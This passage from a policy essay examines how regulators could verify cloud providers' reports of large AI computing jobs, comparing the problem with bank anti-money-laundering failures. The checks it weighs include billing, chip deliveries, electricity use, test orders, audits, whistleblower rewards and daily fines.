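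There are also far fewer firms. FinCEN receives reports from hundreds of thousands of filers, whereas Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect few customers and few American providers. A regulator could examine every large provider closely. These examinations would help only if the regulator ran the right tests, since regular examinations did not end TD Bank's failures.

Each provider would have few jobs to report. Egan and Heim predict that most customers will be far below the threshold and a few far above it. A customer who wants thousands of connected chips generally has to negotiate with a sales team, so people at the provider will know about the order. An employee could read a list of a few hundred large computing jobs in an afternoon, which would have been impossible with Westpac's millions of unreported transfers. But each omission would matter more, because a provider could file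 99% of its reports and still leave out the one training run that the government most needed to know about.

Splitting up a computing job has a bigger downside than splitting up a cash deposit. Ten deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $90,000, but chips in separate places exchange data more slowly, so developers prefer a single large cluster. Tan nevertheless expects that foreign companies could spread training over several clusters to hide its size. The slowdown discourages splitting, but it may shrink as developers get better at working across sites.

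The hardware is also hard to hide. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, a number that has surely grown since 2023. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 10 megawatts can run about 7,000 chips. BIS already recommends extra scrutiny of data centers at this level. A regulator could draw up a reasonably complete list of large data centers before receiving any reports, whereas someone investigating Danske had to find suspicious payments among millions.

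Morgan Lewis says "Data centers are not the police, nor are they even financial institutions", and expects many of their judgments about risk to be wrong. That warning is fair for the parts of a compute record that require judgment. The comparison with banks therefore seems strongest for records of owners, final users and purpose, and weakest for records of chip-hours.

### What a central database would add

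A government could require providers to send it every large customer's chip-hours each month, and it could store the data itself. A provider's managers could not later alter or delete that copy. Officials could also add up a customer's use across several providers, which no single provider can do.

But if the same firms fill the database, it will contain their mistakes. TD Bank sent FinCEN false cash reports, and Amazon's false matches distorted the national figures on abuse images for months. A central database can also make errors harder to notice, because people tend to trust an official total without asking how the data behind it were collected.

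The database would help most if the government also added independent data, such as chip deliveries and electricity use. AUSTRAC needed a second, independent source to notice Commonwealth Bank's missing reports.

### Comparing reports with bills and chip deliveries

The easiest check is to compare the chip-hours a provider reports with those on its bills. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 7.2 million chip-hours in the example would bring in $14.4 million. If the provider reported only two thirds of them, $4.8 million of its revenue would have no matching report.

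A comparison like this would have caught the failures at Commonwealth Bank and Westpac soon after they began, and a similar comparison of payment totals would have exposed the gap in TD Bank's monitoring. It would not have caught the false names in TD's cash reports, because the amounts were right. It would also miss a customer that a provider kept out of both sets of books, though the provider would have to hide the income from its auditors and the tax authorities too.

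No one is billed for a company's internal computing, so an examiner would need the records from the software that assigns chips to the company's own teams. Companies have a reason to keep these records, because AI chips are expensive and teams compete for them. But nobody outside the company would complain if the records were wrong, so an examiner should give them less weight than an invoice that a customer has paid.

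The number of chips delivered to a provider limits how much compute it can supply. A provider that has received 10,000 chips can supply at most 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If it reports more, either its report or the delivery record is wrong. If it reports far less, it has idle chips, unreported customers or chips that have gone elsewhere. Chip sellers' records would also reveal a provider that had never registered with the regulator, as Binance never registered with FinCEN.

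Delivery records go out of date when a buyer moves or resells the chips. Johnson mentions reports that some of the AI chips in $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed may have ended up in China. BIS's warning signs include a data center that can't confirm it has enough power, cooling or space for the chips it has ordered. This is a useful test for resale or relocation because chips that a building can't run are probably going to another building.

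### Estimating chip-hours from power use

Electricity meters provide evidence that does not come from the cloud provider. In the example, 7.2 million chip-hours at 1.4 kilowatts each would use about 10.1 gigawatt-hours. If the provider left a third of the chip-hours out of its report, the remaining 4.8 million would account for only 6.7 gigawatt-hours. The gap of about 3.4 gigawatt-hours would be obvious in a building that held only these chips.

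Idle chips make the calculation much less precise because they still draw some power. If an idle chip and its share of the cooling use 0.4 kilowatts, a provider could explain about 1 gigawatt-hour of the gap by claiming that the missing third of its chips had sat idle. That would leave about 2.4 gigawatt-hours unexplained, which is still a large amount, but it would be smaller if the inspector had assumed that idle chips use more power.

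Idle chips can also hide unreported work. If a customer pays for 10,000 chips and uses only two thirds of them, the provider will honestly report 7.2 million chip-hours, but the building will use 2.4 gigawatt-hours less than the reported chip-hours would require. An unreported job of 2.4 million chip-hours on other, otherwise idle chips in the building would add 2.4 gigawatt-hours and make the total match the report exactly.

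The check is weaker for larger sites. A site with 100,000 busy chips would use about 101 gigawatt-hours in the same month, so the original gap of 3.4 gigawatt-hours would be about 3% of the total. Changes in the weather, or in how hard customers work their chips, could easily cause a difference of that size.

Power use is therefore good for catching a provider that reports nothing or leaves out a whole building. It would help against a provider that behaved like Binance, where investigators used the public blockchain to find activity the exchange had not reported. It would probably miss a failure as small as Commonwealth Bank's, which affected 2.3% of threshold reports. Like the blockchain, a power meter also can't identify the customer.

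The regulator should get the readings from the electricity supplier where it can. A 2024 EU regulation already requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use each year. Those figures come from the operators and cover a whole year, so they are more useful for finding large sites than for checking a particular job.

### Test orders and sample audits

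A regulator could also test a provider by renting computing power through a company that the provider does not recognize. It could then check whether the provider asked who owned the company, noticed a false address and sent a correct report.

Test orders would have worked very well against some past failures. A large cash deposit in one of Commonwealth Bank's machines, followed by a search for the threshold report, would very likely have exposed the missing transaction code. A test order would also have disproved Binance's claim that it blocked American users. Test orders are less useful for finding special treatment of important customers, because a new company with a modest order would not have received the help that Binance gave its VIPs.

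Large tests would be expensive. Renting 10,000 chips for 30 days would cost the government $14.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. It could test identity checks with much smaller orders, or negotiate a large order and cancel before the work began, but neither would show whether the provider counted a large job correctly. To check the count, the regulator could ask a real customer for its own figures.

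Sample audits cover more of a provider's jobs. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that neither the US executive order on AI nor the EU's AI Act had developed a practical system of random inspections. If a provider runs 200 large jobs in a year and misreports ten, a random check of 60 jobs has about a 97% chance of including at least one of the ten. If only one job is misreported, the chance falls to 30%. With only 200 jobs, a regulator could reasonably check them all.

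The auditors must choose their sample from the machines or the bills rather than the provider's list of reports, because a job the provider didn't report will not be on that list. Binance's testers made a similar mistake in 2020 when they left out everyone with an anonymous account. The regulator should also choose and pay the auditors, as the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests.

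Auditing customers' identities would take longer than auditing chip-hours, but Egan and Heim think there are few enough very large customers for officials to investigate some of them directly. Such investigations might have caught many of the shell companies at Danske's branch, but they would be less likely to catch a careful company with real offices and a plausible business.

### Matching reports from customers

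If AI developers had to report how much computing they bought, and providers how much they sold, a regulator could compare the two. Wage reporting works well in much the same way. A developer, like an employer, has a tax reason to record what it pays.

The two reports would have to measure the same thing. Egan and Heim note that a developer may use two to four times as much computing as the final training run needs, because it tries out different versions first. If the developer reported only the final run and the provider reported every chip-hour, their figures could differ by a factor of four even if both were honest. The EU's training figures therefore can't be compared directly with a provider's bills.

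Matching the provider's reports against the customer's would catch a provider whose software skipped a customer, as Westpac's skipped Bank A. It would fail if the provider and customer agreed to give the same false information, as Binance's staff did with the customers they helped to appear foreign. It also wouldn't work for a company that trains models on its own chips, because that company would write both reports.

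### Protection for employees

Employees knew about the failures at TD Bank, Binance and Danske years before the cases ended. Egan and Heim suggest paying people who report violations by cloud providers, as the United States pays people who report money laundering. Congress increased the money laundering rewards in December 2022.

A reward would help most where managers know about a problem and choose to ignore it. If Howard Wilkinson had gone straight to a regulator that could protect him and act on what he knew, Danske's branch might have closed sooner. Employees who handle large cloud orders would also know facts that meters don't record, such as who really negotiated a contract.

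Even with rewards, staff can't report a failure that nobody has noticed or understood, as happened at Commonwealth Bank and for years at Westpac. A cloud provider would need automatic comparisons to catch such mistakes, however well the law protected its staff.

### Fines that grow with delay

A daily fine makes it expensive to delay fixing a compliance program. Each year that TD Bank went without a working program raised its maximum criminal fine by as much as $182.5 million. The bank still did not hurry, perhaps because prosecutors had never sought the full daily amount from anyone. For providers to take a cloud regulator's fines seriously, the regulator would have to apply them early and in small cases.

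Banks offer some encouraging evidence. Egan and Heim recount that regulators hardly enforced the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply across the industry. The penalty was small even then, so other banks probably responded because they saw that the government would punish them at all.

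The right fine for a cloud provider depends on what it gains by not reporting. A fine of $500,000 a day would exceed the revenue from the missing third of the example job within ten days. But a customer worth $10 billion a year brings in about $27 million a day, and a provider might willingly pay $500,000 a day to keep it. A fine based on the value of the customer's whole contract would be harder to treat as a business expense.

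Daily fines are better suited to chip-hours missing from a provider's reports than to failures to report suspicious customers. A provider that faced a heavy fine for each risky customer it failed to report would have good reason to report anyone with a foreign director, and the useful reports would get lost among the others. Fines also can't directly prevent errors that the provider doesn't know about, such as when a billing code changes and the reporting software isn't updated. They can only give the provider a reason to look for errors, which the regulator could strengthen by greatly reducing the fine when a provider finds a gap itself and reports it quickly.
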